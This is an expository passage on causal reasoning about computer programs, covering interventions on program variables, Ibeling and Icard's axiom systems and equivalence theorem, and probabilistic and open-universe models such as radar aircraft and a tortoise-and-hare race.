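With this addition the program still returns the greatest common divisor for every pair of positive integers. On (4,8), the original loop never changes a, so it returns 4 whether or not somebody holds a at 4. But the extended program returns 17 if somebody holds a at 4. Ibeling and Icard write in their 2019 paper on open-universe reasoning that a simulation may respond to the mere fact of an intervention, even if the variable keeps its actual value. This cannot happen in a structural equation model with a unique solution, so they compare programs with equations only after restricting the programs to a class that excludes such responses.

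One way to understand the detecting program is that the intervention sets `a` to 4 and also makes a write fail, and the failure affects the result separately. Weinberger notes that the usual formal operation for interventions predicts a physical action's effects only if the action meets certain conditions on how it influences the chosen variable relative to others. An action that changes the result by a second route is a standard example of what these conditions should exclude.

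Dividing time more finely makes this easier to explain. The test briefly changes a from 4 to 5 and back, so holding a at 4 does change one of its values, the one just after a := a + 1. If every write created a new variable, the intervention would set this variable to 4 instead of 5. The result depends on this variable, so composition would hold again. Indexing variables only by iteration would not be enough, because the test changes a and restores it between one iteration and the next.

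A program can also detect one-time settings, for example by keeping a second copy of a and returning 17 if the two copies ever differ at the start of an iteration. This test does not violate composition in the indexed program, because setting A[1] to the value it would have had anyway leaves the copies equal. Responding to unusual values is therefore consistent with the equations, unlike responding to blocked writes.

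A single intervention may therefore give a misleading answer about a program's causal structure. In ordinary runs, the extended program's result depends on a just as the original's does. But holding a fixed, at any value, triggers code that normally does nothing, and the program returns 17, which might suggest that a has no influence on the result. To find out what a does in ordinary runs, we would have to change it without triggering the test, for example by setting it once after the first iteration.

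### Axioms for four classes of programs

Since programs can detect interventions, very few general principles hold for all of them. Ibeling and Icard's 2018 paper identifies these principles exactly, for four classes of programs. Besides ordinary propositional logic, their systems use three principles that hold for every program:

- If β logically implies γ, then [α]β implies [α]γ.
- [α]α is always true, because holding variables at certain values guarantees that they have those values at the end.
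- If [α](β implies γ) and [α]β are true, then [α]γ is true.

Two further axioms separate the classes. Axiom F states that ⟨α⟩β implies [α]β, which is true of deterministic programs because they have at most one halting run. Axiom D states that [α]β implies ⟨α⟩β, which is true if at least one run halts.

| Class of programs | Axioms added to the three principles |
|---|---|
| All programs | None |
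| Deterministic programs | F |
| Programs that halt on every input and under every intervention | D |
| Deterministic programs that halt on every input and under every intervention | F and D |

Each system is sound and complete for its class, meaning that the statements provable in it are exactly those true of all programs in the class. Composition is not provable in any of the systems, so it can fail even for programs that are deterministic and always halt.

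To prove completeness, Ibeling and Icard show how to build a program for any formula that the axioms do not refute. They first rewrite the formula as a list of alternatives, each stating what should follow from certain interventions, and choose a consistent one. The program tests every variable in the formula to find which ones an intervention is holding fixed. For each intervention in the chosen alternative, the program has a branch that writes the required outcome. If no run should halt, the branch is an infinite loop. If several outcomes should be possible, the branch chooses among them.

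For instance, such a program can satisfy the two statements about the neighbours without representing any looking or preparing. If it detects that only A is being held at 1, it sets B and C to 1. If it detects that A and B are both being held at 1, it sets C to 0. The program is a look-up table for interventions. The logic is so weak because the branch for one intervention need not have anything in common with the branch for another. The same was true of the table models without the composition axiom.

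These programs need only a bounded amount of memory. If the highest-numbered variable in the formula is X_N, the program never uses a variable beyond X_{3N}. The axioms are therefore also complete for machines with finitely many states. Any formula in the language that is true of all such machines is also true of all Turing machines, even though unlimited memory makes a large difference to what a particular program does.

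If any program satisfies a given formula, some look-up program does too, so we can decide whether such a program exists. Ibeling and Icard prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a formula of propositional logic true. It is enough to search look-up programs whose length is limited by the length of the formula, and the effects of each intervention are easy to read from their text.

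### Undecidable questions about a given program

Ibeling and Icard prove, however, that for any α and β that can be true together, no general method can decide whether a given program satisfies ⟨α⟩β. They derive this from a general theorem about the behaviour of programs, but it also follows directly from the halting problem. Given any program p, we can write a new program that runs p in a part of the tape that α and β do not mention, then writes values that make β true and halts. Since α and β are compatible, holding the variables in α fixed does not stop the new program from making β true. The new program therefore satisfies ⟨α⟩β exactly when p halts, so a method that decided ⟨α⟩β would also decide the halting problem.

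As with halting itself, we may still be able to prove the answer for a particular program. For example, the subtraction program with a held at 3 halts exactly when b starts at a positive multiple of 3, so every such conditional is decidable.

Causal graphs have a similar limitation. Icard calls X a direct cause of Y if two interventions that fix every variable except Y, and differ only in the value they give X, lead to different final values of Y. By this definition, a and b are direct causes of each other in the subtraction program. On (3,2), b ends at 1 if a is held at 1, and at 2 if a is held at 2. Likewise, a ends at 1 if b is held at 1, and at 3 if b is held at 3. The neighbours program also has a cycle, since B affects E, E affects C, C affects D and D affects B. Giving each value its own time index would remove both cycles.

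Whether X is a direct cause of Y is only semi-decidable, which means a program can confirm every case where X is a direct cause but not every case where it isn't. To confirm a direct cause, we run pairs of interventions side by side, first one pair for one step, then two pairs for two steps, and so on. If some pair produces different final values of Y, we eventually find it.

To prove that no method exists for the other answers, Icard takes an arbitrary machine that computes a function and builds a program that runs it on X_1 and writes the output to X_2. X_1 is then a direct cause of X_2 exactly when the function is not constant, which no general method can determine. The result holds even for programs that always halt. For any program p, we can write a program that runs p for X_1 steps, then sets X_2 to 1 if p has halted and to 0 otherwise. This program always halts. If p never halts, X_2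 is 0 for every X_1. If p halts, X_2 is 0 when X_1 is 0 and 1 when X_1 is large enough. A method that could always tell whether X_1 is a direct cause of X_2 would therefore solve the halting problem.

It follows that the causal graph of any program is computably enumerable, which means that some program can list the graph's arrows, perhaps without ever finishing. Icard also proves the converse, that every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program. In his proof sketch, the program looks for the first two variables that are not 0. It then goes through the list of arrows until it finds the arrow it needs between them, and copies the value of one variable to the other.

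As sketched, this program can have a causal arrow that the graph lacks. Suppose the graph's only arrows are from X_1 to X_2 and from X_2 to X_3. Hold X_2 at 2, let X_3 start at 1, and keep the variables after X_3 at 0. If X_1 is 0, the program copies 2 into X_3. If X_1 is 2, the first two non-zero variables are X_1 and X_2, so the program copies X_1 into X_2 instead, which has no effect because X_2 is held fixed, and halts with X_3 still at 1. X_1 is therefore a direct cause of X_3 under the definition.

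The theorem is still true, and we can repair the proof with the test for interventions. The new program adds 1 to each variable in turn until it finds one that changes. If we hold every variable except Y fixed, this variable is Y. The program then goes through the list of arrows, and for each arrow into Y from some X, it reads X. If X is not 0, it copies X to Y and halts. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y, we can hold X first at 1 and then at 2, with every other variable except Y at 0, and Y will end at 1 and then at 2. If there is no such arrow, the program never copies X to Y, and the value of X makes no difference to what happens to Y.

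A program's causal graph can have cycles, variables with infinitely many direct causes, and almost any other pattern. The one general restriction is that some program must be able to list the arrows. In a finite structural equation model, the missing arrows are as informative as the others, because they show which variables we can change without directly affecting Y. For programs, no general method can confirm that an arrow is missing, but we can sometimes do so by reading the particular program. For example, if no instruction reads a variable c, and none tests whether a write to c has taken effect, then holding c at different values cannot change a or b.

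## When equations and programs give the same answers

Programs in general obey so few causal laws that many match no structural equation model. In 2018, Ibeling called for a description of the programs that do obey composition and similar principles. A year later, Ibeling and Icard gave one in their paper on open-universe reasoning. They defined a restricted class of programs and proved that each one gives the same answers, under every computable intervention, as some structural equation model with a time map and computable equations. Conversely, every such model has a matching program in the class.

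### The restricted class

Each program is a deterministic Turing machine with two tapes. It can write and erase freely on its work tape. The variable tape has one square for each of infinitely many variables, and all the squares start blank. The program runs forever, filling in the variable tape as it goes. If every square eventually gets a value, the resulting assignment is the program's solution.

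As before, an intervention fixes chosen squares from the start. It may now cover infinitely many squares, and it is computable if a program can compute which squares it fixes and their values. Inputs are ordinary variables. The subtraction program for (12,8) writes 12 to A_0 and 8 to B_0, and we try another input by intervening on those two variables.

A program belongs to the class if it meets four conditions:

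- **Write-once.** The program writes each variable at most once.
- **Functionality.** Fixing a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, whatever other interventions are in place.
- **Time map.** A computable function gives each variable a natural number, and if X influences Y, then X has the smaller number.
- **Solvability.** The program has a solution under every computable intervention.

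The original subtraction program is far from meeting these conditions. It overwrites a and b, which influence each other, and on input (3,2) it never finishes if a is held at 3. If it also counts its iterations, it violates functionality, because holding a at its final value from the start changes the count.

Giving each value its own variable, as in A[t] and B[t], satisfies the write-once condition but doesn't guarantee the others. The write-once condition prevents a program from detecting an intervention by changing a variable and reading it back, as in the earlier test, but the program can still read a square before filling it. Suppose the step-indexed program checks the square for A_1 before filling it and, if it already has a value, writes 17 to A_2. On (12,8), setting A_1 to 4, the value it would have had anyway, changes A_2 from 4 to 17. The functionality condition excludes this program.

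The time map condition excludes programs like the following, which writes 0 to every variable except P and Q. If only P already has a value, the program copies it to Q. If only Q has one, the program copies it to P. If neither has one, it writes 0 to both. This program meets the other three conditions, but P and Q influence each other. No equations match it, because they would have to be the earlier pair P = Q and Q = P, which has two solutions, while the program produces only one.

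Solvability excludes the step-indexed program of the previous section, even without interventions. On (12,8) that program stops after two iterations, so A_3 stays blank forever. To join the class, it must continue after its loop has ended:

```
A[0] := 12;  B[0] := 8;  t := 0
repeat forever:
    if A[t] = B[t]:  H[t] := 1
    else:            H[t] := 0
    if H[t] = 1:          A[t+1] := A[t];         B[t+1] := B[t]
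    else if A[t] > B[t]:  A[t+1] := A[t] − B[t];  B[t+1] := B[t]
    else:                 A[t+1] := A[t];         B[t+1] := B[t] − A[t]
    t := t + 1
```

The counter t is on the work tape, and a write to a square that already has a value does nothing. This program meets all four conditions. The machine itself never halts, and it records the halting of the original loop as H_2 = 1 on the variable tape. For the model to be solvable, the modeller must decide what the variables do after the loop halts, but solvability does not determine which choice to make. A version with a latched flag, or one that writes "none" at every later step, also belongs to the class.

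### From equations to a program

Suppose we have a model with a time map and a machine that computes its equations. The matching program goes through all the variables in an endless loop and calls the same procedure on each. For a variable X, the procedure works as follows:

1. If the square for X already has a value, stop.
2. Otherwise, start the machine that computes the equation for X.
3. When that machine asks for the value of another variable Y, look at the square for Y. If it has a value, supply it.
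4. If the square for Y is blank and Y has a smaller time than X, run this procedure on Y first and then supply the result.
5. If the square is blank and Y does not have a smaller time, supply an arbitrary value.
6. Write the machine's answer to the square for X.

The arbitrary value in step 5 does not affect the result, because the equation for X depends only on variables with smaller times, even if the machine reads others. The procedure always ends, because each call in step 4 is for a variable with a smaller time and times cannot fall below 0.

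Suppose the program reaches A_2 first in the subtraction model for (12,8), with the variable tape still blank. The equation for A_2 uses H_1, which depends on A_1 and B_1. These in turn depend on H_0, A_0 and B_0. The program writes A_0 = 12, B_0 = 8 and H_0 = 0, then A_1 = 4, B_1 = 8 and H_1 = 0, and finally A_2 = 4. If an intervention has set A_1 to 6, the program finds that value on the tape and does not compute A_1. It then gets H_1 = 0 and A_2 = 6, as the equations require.

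An intervention replaces an equation with a constant. Similarly, when a square is already filled, the program keeps its value and skips the computation. By induction on time, the program therefore writes exactly the values that solve the altered equations. It also satisfies functionality, even though it checks whether squares are blank, because skipping a computation makes no difference when the square already holds the value the computation would have produced.

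### From a program to equations

In the other direction, we start with a program in the class and need an equation for each variable X. To find the equation's value for a given assignment to the other variables, we hold them all at that assignment, run the program until it writes X, and take the number it writes.

To get the equation for A_2 in the subtraction program, for example, we can hold A_1 at 9, B_1 at 5, H_1 at 0, and all other variables at any values. The program then sets A_2 to 4. If we change only H_1, to 1, it sets A_2 to 9. Without interventions, H_1 is never 1 when A_1 and B_1 are unequal, but the equation still needs a value for this case. This is why the class requires a solution under every computable intervention, including those that fix all variables but one.

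Three things remain to be proved, and each uses a different condition.

First, the equation for X must depend only on variables with smaller times than X. Suppose two assignments agree on all of those variables but give X different values. The program reads only finitely many squares before it writes X in each case, so, as in the earlier proof about local models, we can change the first assignment into the second, one variable at a time, until X changes. The last variable we changed influences X, so the time map gives it a smaller time than X. This is a contradiction, because the two assignments agree on all such variables.

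Second, the program's solution under an intervention must solve the equations under the same intervention. For any variable X that the intervention does not set, the equation gives the value the program writes to X when every other variable is held at its value in the solution. By functionality, holding variables at values they already have changes nothing, so the program writes the value X has in the solution.

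Third, the equations must have no other solution. They have a time map, so under each intervention they have exactly one, and solvability guarantees that the program has one too. By the second step, the two are the same. (Ibeling and Icard prove this last part by an induction over times, but uniqueness gives it directly.)

Without solvability, only one direction of the theorem holds. Ibeling and Icard consider a wider class in which models may "crash" under some interventions. Every model whose equations sometimes have no value still has a matching program, but they report simple counterexamples to the converse. For example, suppose a program runs forever without writing anything unless an intervention sets X or Y, in which case it writes 0 to every remaining variable. When we set X to 0, any matching equations must allow the solution in which all variables are 0, so the equations for all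 variables other than X give 0 at that assignment. Setting Y to 0 shows that the equation for X gives 0 there as well. The all-zero assignment therefore satisfies every equation when nobody intervenes, but the program then has no solution.

### The axioms that return

In the restricted class, what-if statements follow the same logic as in finite acyclic models. Ibeling and Icard start from the axioms for deterministic programs that always halt and add two more axioms for variables with two values.

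One axiom is composition, which programs in general can violate, and the other is recursiveness. Under recursiveness, if switching X_1 between 0 and 1 switches X_2 in some context, switching X_2 switches X_3 in some context, and so on up to X_k, then switching X_k does not switch X_1 in any context. The resulting system is sound and complete, meaning it proves exactly the formulas that are true in every program of the class, or equivalently in every matching equation model. The system implies the reversibility axiom, which the table of settled values violated. It also implies all the principles about counterfactuals used in Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl's algorithm for determining when a causal effect can be calculated from observational data.

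The return of these laws is not very surprising, because the definition of the class nearly assumes them. Functionality is composition stated about programs instead of formulas, and the time map rules out circular influence. The theorem also shows that nothing else separates the two kinds of model, so once a program meets the four conditions, no question about interventions can reveal whether equations or a running machine produced the answers.

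The axioms also cannot distinguish a loop from a circuit. To prove completeness, Ibeling and Icard take any formula that the axioms do not refute and build a model in which it is true. In this model, a finite table computes each variable in the formula from the earlier ones, and every other variable is always 0. So any formula true of all such essentially finite models is also true of every unrolled loop.

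We can add a symbol for "X influences Y" to the language. With finitely many variables, the symbol is shorthand for a long formula that lists every context in which X might make a difference. With infinitely many variables, there is no such finite list, so the symbol needs its own axioms. Ibeling and Icard add one axiom stating that X influences Y if a pair of conditionals shows X making a difference to Y, and another stating that influence never runs in a circle. For the local subclass, they also add that influence is transitive. Their completeness proof builds a model of a given formula, with an extra variable for each pair X and Y where X influences Y according to the formula. This variable is normally 0, and setting it to 1 makes Y copy X. X can thus influence Y even though none of the conditionals in the formula would reveal it.

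### What becomes easy and what stays hard

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some model. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete for both the restricted class and unrestricted programs, so having infinitely many variables makes the problem no harder than it is for finite models. A proof that a formula is satisfiable consists of an order for its variables and their values under each intervention in the formula. To check the proof, we look for a variable whose equation would have to give two different values for the same values of the earlier variables.

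The story of Alf's neighbours fails this check. Setting A to 1 makes B and C both 1, but setting A and B to 1 makes C 0. A and B are 1 in both cases, so the variables before C have the same values whatever order we choose. But C differs, so no model in the restricted class fits the story.

For unrestricted programs, it is undecidable whether a what-if statement about a particular program is true. In the restricted class, we can check one by running the altered program until it has written the variables that the statement mentions, and solvability guarantees that it will.

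Questions of influence remain hard, because they concern infinitely many possible interventions. Ibeling and Icard say that checking whether one variable influences another in a given model may be undecidable in general. It is certainly undecidable with integer variables. For any program p, we can build a model with three variables: X and N, which are always 0 unless an intervention sets them, and Y, which equals X if p halts within N steps and 0 otherwise. Each equation is easy to compute, and the model has a time map. But X influences Y exactly when p halts, because Y changes with X once N is set high enough if p halts, and Y is always 0 if it doesn't.

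The same holds when each variable has only two values. The construction uses an infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s that has no computable infinite path, which Stephen Kleene showed how to build. We replace N with infinitely many binary variables. To compute Y, we read them in order until the sequence leaves the tree, then set Y equal to X if p has halted within that number of steps. Every computable assignment eventually leaves the tree, so Y always has a value, but for any number of steps, some computable assignment stays in the tree at least that long.

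No general method can decide whether a program belongs to the class. For any program p, we can write a program that runs p one step at a time, writes 0 to the next variable after each step, and stops if p halts. This new program meets all four conditions exactly when p never halts. Programmers therefore have to write their code in a form that guarantees membership, as in the step-indexed code.

### Adding chance

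In 2020, Ibeling and Icard extended the equivalence to programs that make random choices. The program gets a third, read-only tape containing an endless sequence of fair coin flips. In the equations, the exogenous variables are infinitely many independent coin flips. Ibeling and Icard proved that for each computable model there is a program that gives the same probability distribution over the variables under every computable intervention, and vice versa. For any fixed sequence of flips, both the program and the equations are deterministic, so the earlier theorem applies to each sequence separately.

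Suppose a faulty subtraction program skips each subtraction with probability 1/2. On (12,8) it needs two successful subtractions to finish. Of the eight equally likely outcomes for the first three iterations, four contain at least two successes, so the program finishes within three iterations with probability 1/2. Setting A_1 to 4 raises this probability to 3/4, because the program then needs only one success in the remaining two iterations.

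Ibeling and Icard study three languages for such claims. The first describes only probabilities of what happens, such as the 1/2. The second also covers probabilities under an intervention, such as the 3/4. The third can combine what happens with what would have happened, as in "the program does not finish within three iterations, but would have finished if A_1 had been 4". This has probability 1/4, because the first subtraction must fail and exactly one of the next two must succeed. Each language has a complete axiom system that holds for both the equations and the programs. A computer can decide whether a formula in any of the three languages is satisfiable using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

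The 2020 paper also weakens the time-map condition, requiring only that direct influence be well-founded, so that no chain of causes goes back forever. Its brief proof reuses the earlier construction, which compares the times of two variables, but the new definition of a computable model no longer supplies computable times. A small change fixes this, because the paper assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values. The program can instead try every possible value for each blank square that the equation for X reads, and write the value of X once all the attempts agree. They eventually agree, because once the program has filled in the causes of X, the remaining blank squares don't affect the result.

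### How much of a loop the theorem covers

The theorem covers every finite stage of a loop. Under all computable interventions, the equations and the program give the same values to the variables for the state after any number of iterations, the flag at that point, and whether the program has returned by then. The theorem does not cover a square that the program writes only on halting. If such a square R holds the subtraction program's result, it stays blank after an intervention sets B_1 to 0 on (12,8), so the program has no solution. For the reasons given earlier, no general method can fill in "undefined" instead, and R cannot be included in a time map. The weaker condition of 2020 also excludes R, because R still stays blank when the program runs forever.

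*Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* proves that models whose equations act with a delay can simulate linear bounded automata, which are Turing machines limited to the stretch of tape that their input occupies. With countably many variables, such models can simulate any Turing machine. Simulation alone does not establish that interventions on the machine and on the model have matching effects. The paper leaves for future work the question of whether two structurally different models behave alike under interventions, which is the kind of match the 2019 theorem establishes.

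The match matters for the claim that computations have a causal structure that physical systems can share. Geiger and colleagues cite the 2019 theorem and Icard's earlier paper for "a close formal correspondence" between programs and causal models. They then treat a Turing machine as a causal model whose variables are its tape cells, with interventions that hold cells fixed by blocking rewrites. Icard's definition of an intervention applies directly to such cells, but the equivalence theorem does not, because an ordinary Turing machine rewrites its cells, and a program with rewritable variables can violate composition and so match no equations.

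The theorem does support a modified version of their treatment. If we use a separate variable for each cell at each step, the machine becomes a program in the restricted class, with an acyclic equation model that gives the same answers. Holding a cell fixed then means setting infinitely many variables, one for each step, which the theorem allows. Geiger and colleagues could easily accept this change, since they already allow unravelling cyclic systems through time. But the variables are then no longer the cells of the tape, and the machine's final output is not among them.

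The theorem also does not determine which of a program's values should count as variables. A program could read A_0 and B_0, do all its subtractions on the work tape and write only the greatest common divisor to R, with an extra test so that it also finishes when an input is 0. If it fills the remaining squares with 0, it meets all four conditions, and its matching model is the single equation R = gcd(A_0,B_0) plus constants. The program that writes every A_t and B_t also meets the conditions, but its matching model has an equation for every step. Both programs contain the same loop, but only the second model can help establish that a device runs that loop.

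## Probabilistic programs and unknown numbers of objects

A model may need an unlimited number of variables even if it describes no computation, because the modeller may not know how many objects there are. Probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run, can express such models. The program draws the number of objects at random and then repeats a step once for each object, so the draw determines how many times the loop runs and which variables exist.

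### Aircraft on a radar screen

The standard example of an open-universe model comes from Brian Milch and his co-authors, published in 2005. As Ibeling and Icard retell it, an unknown number of aircraft appear as identical blips on a radar screen, and the blips give noisy information about the aircraft's positions and speeds. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) adds that a blip may match no aircraft and that one aircraft may produce several blips.

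The blips do not determine how many aircraft there are. Suppose there are one, two or three aircraft, with equal probability, and the radar detects each one independently with probability 0.9 and makes no other errors. If the screen shows two blips, there must be two or three aircraft. Two aircraft would produce two blips with probability 0.81, and three would do so with probability 0.243, so the probability that there is a third, undetected aircraft is 0.243/1.053, or about 23 per cent.

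Milch and his co-authors wrote the example in their own language, BLOG (Bayesian Logic). According to *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), BLOG drops two common assumptions, that we know all the objects in advance and that different names always refer to different objects. Its programs contain what *Swift* (2016) calls number statements. One of them gives an urn between 1 and 20 balls, with each number equally likely, and the program then draws a colour for each ball. A Poisson distribution would set no upper limit, because it gives every whole number some probability. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (2012) describes a radar model with aeroplanes and helicopters, in which only helicopters can cause the flashes that rotor blades produce on the screen, so the variables that matter depend on each object's type as well as on the number of objects.

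Ibeling and Icard want to use such a model to answer causal questions too, such as whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100. In the small example, the radar would miss at least one of 101 aircraft with a probability above 0.9999. A model with variables for only three aircraft cannot express the question. Adding more variables does not solve this, because an intervention can exceed any fixed limit, as with the unrolled loop.

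### Students and pencils

Icard uses an example about an exam. A student is prepared if they brought a pencil or if there are enough spare pencils for everyone who needs one. If there are too few, nobody gets one. His program, slightly rewritten, is:

```
M := 0 or 1 at random
N := a random number
if M = 1:  C := N
else:      C := a random number
for i from 1 to N:  S[i] := 1 or 2 at random
if C ≥ the number of i with S[i] = 1:  E := 1
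else:                                  E := 0
for i from 1 to N:  A[i] := the larger of S[i] and E + 1
```

N is the number of students and C is the number of spare pencils. If M is 1, some mechanism supplies as many pencils as there are students. S[i] is 2 if student i brought a pencil and 1 if not, and A[i] is 2 if student i is prepared and 1 if not. Both are 0 ("undefined") if there is no student i.

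Suppose we learn that all the students are prepared. Would they still be prepared if there had been five more? Let N be 3 and C be 2, and let only student 1 have brought a pencil, so the two spare pencils are just enough. If five more students come without pencils, seven students need one. If M is 0, nobody gets one and all seven are unprepared. If M is 1, there are eight pencils and everyone is prepared.

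If we don't know M, the observation is evidence about it. Suppose M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and without the mechanism everyone would be prepared only one time in ten. After we learn that everyone is prepared, the probability that M is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The probability that everyone would still be prepared with five more students is therefore at least about 0.91.

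To evaluate "five more," we have to find the value of N in the actual run and then hold N at that value plus five. This is not an intervention in Icard's sense, which holds a variable at a chosen number, because the number here depends on the run.

### What "undefined" does to what-if statements

The rest of the program treats the value 0 as an ordinary number, which can cause trouble. In the run with three students and two spare pencils, suppose somebody holds S[8] at 1, although there is no student 8. The program counts every i with S[i] = 1, so it now counts three students without a pencil, sets E to 0 and leaves students 2 and 3 unprepared. A[8] stays 0 because the last loop ends at student 3.

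The modeller can repair this by counting only students up to N, in which case setting S[8] has no effect, or by treating the intervention as adding students up to number 8. Setting S[8], like setting A_5 in a subtraction run that ended at step 2, intervenes on something the run lacks, and the program's text does not determine what that should mean. "All the students are prepared" also needs a convention. Icard takes it to mean that no A[i] is 1, so it is true when there are no students.

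The program's causal graph has an arrow from N to every S[i], but a larger class does not cause student 2 to forget a pencil. The class size only determines whether there is a student 2. Icard acknowledges that his framework blurs such distinctions. He considers this an advantage for studying language, because one method then covers both "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken" and "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue". It is a drawback for claims about what happens inside a device.

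Ibeling and Icard count the radar program among those that match a set of computable equations. It helps that the program draws the number of aircraft first, because if it draws 60, it can immediately write "undefined" for the position of the 77th. A program in which students keep arriving until a coin comes up tails would be different. At most 77 flips would settle whether there is a 77th student, but the total number of students would be the result of a loop, and no number of heads in a row would settle it.

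### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

Icard's probabilistic programs, like those in the 2020 equivalence theorem, read fair coin flips from an extra tape of 0s and 1s. A run that halts after reading exactly k flips has probability 1/2^k. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that produce it.

Suppose a program uses two fair coin flips to choose b from 0, 1, 2 and 3, then runs the subtraction program on (3,b). It returns 1 if b is 1 or 2, returns 3 if b is 3, and runs forever if b is 0. The output is therefore 1 with probability 1/2 and 3 with probability 1/4, for a total of 3/4. An assignment of probabilities whose total may be less than 1 is called a semi-measure. If an intervention holds a at 3, the program halts only when b is 3, so the total falls to 1/4.

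Ibeling extends this to conditionals. A conditional's probability is the probability of getting a sequence of flips that makes it true. The conditional "if a were held at 3, the result would be 17" has probability 0 under the reading that requires the altered run to halt, and 3/4 under the weaker reading, which also counts the conditional as true when the altered run never halts.

Icard (2017) proves in *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination* that probabilistic programs produce exactly the enumerable semi-measures. A semi-measure is enumerable if a program can compute, for each output, a series of estimates that never decrease and that converge to the output's probability. For any probabilistic program, we can get such estimates by trying ever longer sequences of coin flips and adding up the probabilities of those that have led to the output so far.

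For the converse, we build a program from the estimates. Each time the estimate for an output rises, we assign that output a new piece of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to the rise. The program reads its coin flips as the binary digits of a number in the interval. When the digits so far confine the number to one piece, the program prints that piece's output and halts. If the number lies in a part that is never assigned to any output, the program runs forever.

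If we know the total is 1, we can also approximate each probability from above by subtracting the estimates for all the other outputs from 1. Otherwise, we cannot tell at any stage whether the missing probability belongs to runs that will end later or runs that will never end.

### Whether to require halting with probability 1

Much of the theory of probabilistic programs covers only those that halt with probability 1. One reason is that their output probabilities can be computed to any accuracy. Another is that a single machine can condition any of them on any observation that a program can check and that has positive probability.

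Requiring a program to halt on every sequence of coin flips would be too strict, because it would rule out even drawing a uniform random number from 1 to 7. With k fair flips, every probability is a multiple of 1/2^k, and 1/7 is not, so the program needs a loop with no fixed bound. The usual method makes three flips, which have eight equally likely results, and starts again if the eighth comes up. It halts with probability 1, but runs forever if the eighth result comes up every time.

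Icard argues that models of the mind should not be required to halt even with probability 1. His example is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at position 5 and moves forward 1 at every step. The hare starts at 0, and at each step it jumps with probability 1/4, by a random distance from 1 to 7. The program stops when the hare has caught up. The average jump is 4, so the hare also moves forward 1 per step on average. The expected change in the tortoise's lead is therefore 0 at each step, and with probability 1 the lead eventually falls to 0 or below. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, the program would have a positive probability of never halting.

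In practice the two races look the same. Icard simulated the fair one, stopping any run that reached ten million steps. He reports that about 75 per cent of runs ended within 100 steps and about 0.01 per cent reached the limit. A standard estimate for random walks agrees with the first figure but gives about 0.08 per cent for the second. The higher figure also fits better with the average run length he reports, which is tens of thousands of steps. By a similar estimate, if the tortoise moved 1.0001 at each step, about 3 runs in 10,000 would never end. An observer could hardly tell these from very long runs of the fair race.

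One objection is that anyone who gives up after ten million steps is really using a program that always halts. Icard answers that we still describe the simulation with an unbounded while-loop because this is clearer, and that the same objection would apply to every program with such a loop. He adds that a learner who builds programs from additions and loops could hardly construct the fair race without also being able to construct the unfair one. The learner also could not rule out unfair races by testing, since deciding whether a program halts with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem.

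Giving up the requirement makes conditioning harder. The probability of X given Y is the probability of both divided by the probability of Y. If we can approximate these two probabilities only from below, and don't know how close we are, we can't tell how close our estimate of the ratio is. Icard shows that conditioning still works if a program that halts can check the observation. For example, we can condition the unfair race on the tortoise having taken at least 15 steps, but his method does not cover the observation that the hare never catches up.

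Causal models give a further reason to side with Icard, which he does not mention. If an intervention holds the hare at 0, even the fair race never ends, just as holding `a` fixed can keep the subtraction program from halting. Ibeling studies the programs that halt with probability 1 under every intervention, which excludes the fair race. A modeller who insists on halting with probability 1 must therefore give up either this very simple program or the question of what would happen if the hare stayed at 0.

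### The hare at time 2

Icard's paper on programs as causal models has another version of the race, with a separate variable for each position:

```
T[0] := 1;  H[0] := 0;  t := 0
while H[t] < T[t]:
    T[t+1] := T[t] + 1
    H[t+1] := H[t]
    with probability 1/4:  H[t+1] := H[t] + a random number from 1 to 7
    t := t + 1
```

Icard gives the probability that the hare has caught up at time 2 (H[2] ≥ T[2]) as about 0.36. To check this, we need the jump probabilities, which are 21/28 for staying put and 1/28 for each distance from 1 to 7.

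At time 1 the tortoise is at 2, so the race ends there if the hare jumps by at least 2, which has probability 6/28, or 168/784. Otherwise the hare is at 0 or 1, and the tortoise moves on to 3. From 0 the hare must jump by at least 3, and from 1 by at least 2. The probability that the race reaches time 2 and the hare catches up then is

(21/28)(5/28) + (1/28)(6/28) = 111/784, or about 0.14.

The published figure, 279/784, is the sum of the two. It includes the runs that had already halted at time 1, although these have no positions at time 2. Their H[2] and T[2] still have the starting value 0, so they are counted because 0 ≥ 0 is true.

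We could also ask where the hare would be if the race never stopped. After a first jump of 2, it catches up at time 2 if it jumps again, by any distance, and after a first jump of 3 or more it has caught up even if it stays put. The probability is then 258/784.

| Meaning of "the hare has caught up at time 2" | Probability | Probability if H[1] is held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H[2] ≥ T[2], with unwritten variables equal to 0 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
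| The race always continues | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| The race reaches time 2, and the hare catches up then | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The last column is the same in every row because, with the hare at 1 and the tortoise at 2, the race always reaches time 2, and the hare then needs a jump of at least 2. Putting the hare at 1 lowers the probability in the first two rows but raises it in the third. In the first row, it also matters whether the hare must be "at least level" or "ahead". The probability that H[2] > T[2] is only 0.11, because 0 > 0 is false and the halted runs therefore don't count toward it.

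### Abduction, action and prediction

The probabilities in the table describe the race in general, but a counterfactual is about a particular run that we have observed. To evaluate a counterfactual, the computer scientist Judea Pearl updates the model on the observations (abduction), makes the intervention (action), and runs the altered model forward (prediction).

Icard applies this to a race in which the hare jumped by 1, stayed put, and then jumped by 3. At time 3 the hare and the tortoise were both at 4, and the race ended. The question is whether the hare would have caught up by time 3 if it had not jumped at time 1.

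| Time | Tortoise | Hare, observed | Hare, with H[1] held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | race over | 3 plus a new jump |

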